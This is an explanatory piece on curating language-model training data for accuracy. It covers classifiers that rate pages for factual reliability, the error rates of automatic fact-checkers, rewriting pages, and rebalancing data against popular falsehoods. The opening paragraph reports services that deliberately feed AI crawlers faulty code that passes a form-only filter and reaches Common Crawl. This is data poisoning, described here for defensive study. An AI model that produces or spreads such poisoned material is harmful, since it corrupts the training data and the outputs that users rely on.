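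Some website owners use services that deliberately give AI crawlers faulty material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the code from one such service contained errors, but that it passed a public filter almost as often as real code did. The filter checked the code's form but not its correctness. Text and code from such services have already reached Common Crawl.

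### Selecting text for accuracy

Godey and colleagues built a classifier that takes accuracy into account. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 500,000 French and English pages as low, medium or high quality, based on their factual reliability and use of credible sources, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A smaller model then learned to predict these labels and applied them to 6.5 billion English pages. This took about 2,800 hours of time on GPUs, the kind of chip that runs AI models.

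The small model had an F1 score of 75%. Of the pages it labelled high, Llama had labelled 73% high and only 3% low. These figures again measure agreement with Llama, which can judge a claim only by what it has learned. Each label also combines all six criteria, so a clear and detailed page can get a high rating despite a wrong date. The small model reads only the first 512 tokens of each page, and its accuracy on individual claims is unknown.

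Having a large model read every page would take a lot of compute. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which is built on a 110-million-parameter model, over FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 640 times as large, so if compute grows in proportion to size, it would need about 3.8 million GPU hours to read the same text. Meta used 1.46 million GPU hours to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Newer small models would reduce the compute needed, but searching for evidence about each claim would increase it.

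Published fact-checks cover very little training text. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tests AI fact-checkers on claims from two collections that professional organisations had checked. After filtering, the collections contained about 67,500 claims in many languages, while the FineWeb training dataset alone has 15 trillion tokens.

Even a good automatic checker would remove many accurate statements. Suppose 7% of claims are false, which is roughly the share of refuting pages that Mohri and colleagues found in three of their four subjects. If a checker catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it removes 63 false claims and about 47 true ones out of every 1,000 claims. The share of false claims falls from 7% to 0.8%. But if the curator drops every page with a flagged claim, a page with 20 claims, all true, has a 64% chance of being removed (1 − 0.95²⁰),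 assuming the checker's mistakes are independent.

The checker's mistakes would probably also be concentrated on obscure or surprising facts, where it has little information to rely on. If it flags everything it does not recognise, it removes true and false claims about little-known subjects at the same rate, so the filter does not help there.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two ways to filter individual claims in fine-tuning data. One keeps claims that reference documents support, and the other keeps claims that the model itself judges to be true. The model's selection contained a smaller share of supported claims, but training on it produced more accurate writing. The researchers controlled for length because removing more claims can shorten a model's answers and so affect their measured accuracy.

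One possible explanation is that training a model to state facts it has not already learned also teaches it to guess. If so, the effect of fine-tuning depends on more than the accuracy of the text. In pretraining, where a model has to acquire its knowledge, selecting only text that agrees with an earlier model would preserve that model's errors and leave out new discoveries.

### Rewriting pages

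Rewriting keeps more of the original text. A language model can turn a disorganised page into a tutorial or a set of questions and answers, and might correct errors as it goes. But it can also introduce errors. If a share p of the claims is correct, and rewriting fixes a share c of the wrong claims and spoils a share d of the correct ones, accuracy improves only when

$$(1-p)\,c > p\,d$$

When 93% of the claims are correct and the model fixes half of the wrong ones, it must introduce errors into fewer than 3.8% of the correct ones to make the text more accurate. For obscure facts, the model fixes close to none of the wrong claims because it has not learned the right answers, so almost any error it adds makes the text less accurate overall.

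Common checks on rewritten data can miss factual errors. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) includes a search for benchmark questions that slipped in during rewriting. In the worst case, 0.057% of about 10.5 million rewritten documents shared a ten-item sequence with a benchmark. This suggests that few questions leaked in, but a search for copied sequences cannot detect an error such as a wrong date.

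### Choosing a remedy

Scattered errors seldom justify dropping a page, since most of its text is correct and the errors on different pages largely cancel out. They matter more when a fact appears only once or twice, because the training data may then contain only a version with a typo. Adding accurate texts about the fact helps in that case, as does keeping some duplicates. For the Gaperon data, Godey and colleagues used a collection that removes duplicates and then gives documents extra weight according to how many copies there were. However, this favours whatever people copied most, which would include popular falsehoods.

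Coherent falsehoods require a larger change in the balance of the data. Suppose 60 texts in 100 give the same wrong answer to a question and 40 give the right one. For a frequency-matching model, a curator can reach a given probability for the right answer in any of three ways:

| Probability of the right answer | Accurate texts to add | False texts to drop | Weight of each false text if all stay |
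|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 140 | 47 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 500 | 56 | 0.07 |

500 short texts are a tiny addition to a corpus of trillions of tokens, and adding them does not require finding all the false texts. The curator still has to know which answer is right. Varied texts that explain the right answer should work better than copies of one sentence.

Labels are less reliable when false text is coherent. A consistent source label can help a model discount a website that other texts often contradict, but in *Believe It or Not*, a warning at the top of a false document had little effect. Rewriting false text has to change the whole story, because the bushfire posts still misled a model after researchers corrected the number of arrests.

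Filler is easier to remove than false text because a curator can recognise it without knowing whether anything on the page is true. Removing it line by line keeps the useful text around it. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes using a language model to label low-quality lines and training a classifier to find more of them. GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text reached higher accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, with up to 25% less data. The cleaned text had not yet been compared with text cut at random, so part of the gain may have had another cause. Developers with enough computing power may not need to remove filler at all, because large models did well on unfiltered web text.

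### The case for keeping some bad text

A model may also need examples of bad text to recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes training 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on mixtures of clean web pages and 4chan posts. Adding toxic posts made the base models write more toxic text, but it also made toxicity a more distinct signal in their internal activity. When researchers suppressed that signal during writing, the models trained on some toxic text had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than those trained only on clean pages.

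Keeping some false text in the training data may similarly help a model learn to distinguish it from true text. Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks developed no lasting distinction between the two when all their training texts were true. But toxicity is often visible in the wording, while a model can recognise a well-written falsehood only if it has learned the relevant facts. A curator who keeps false text for this purpose therefore needs enough accurate text on the same subject. Curators also have little reason to add falsehoods deliberately, because current filters already leave plenty of them in the data.
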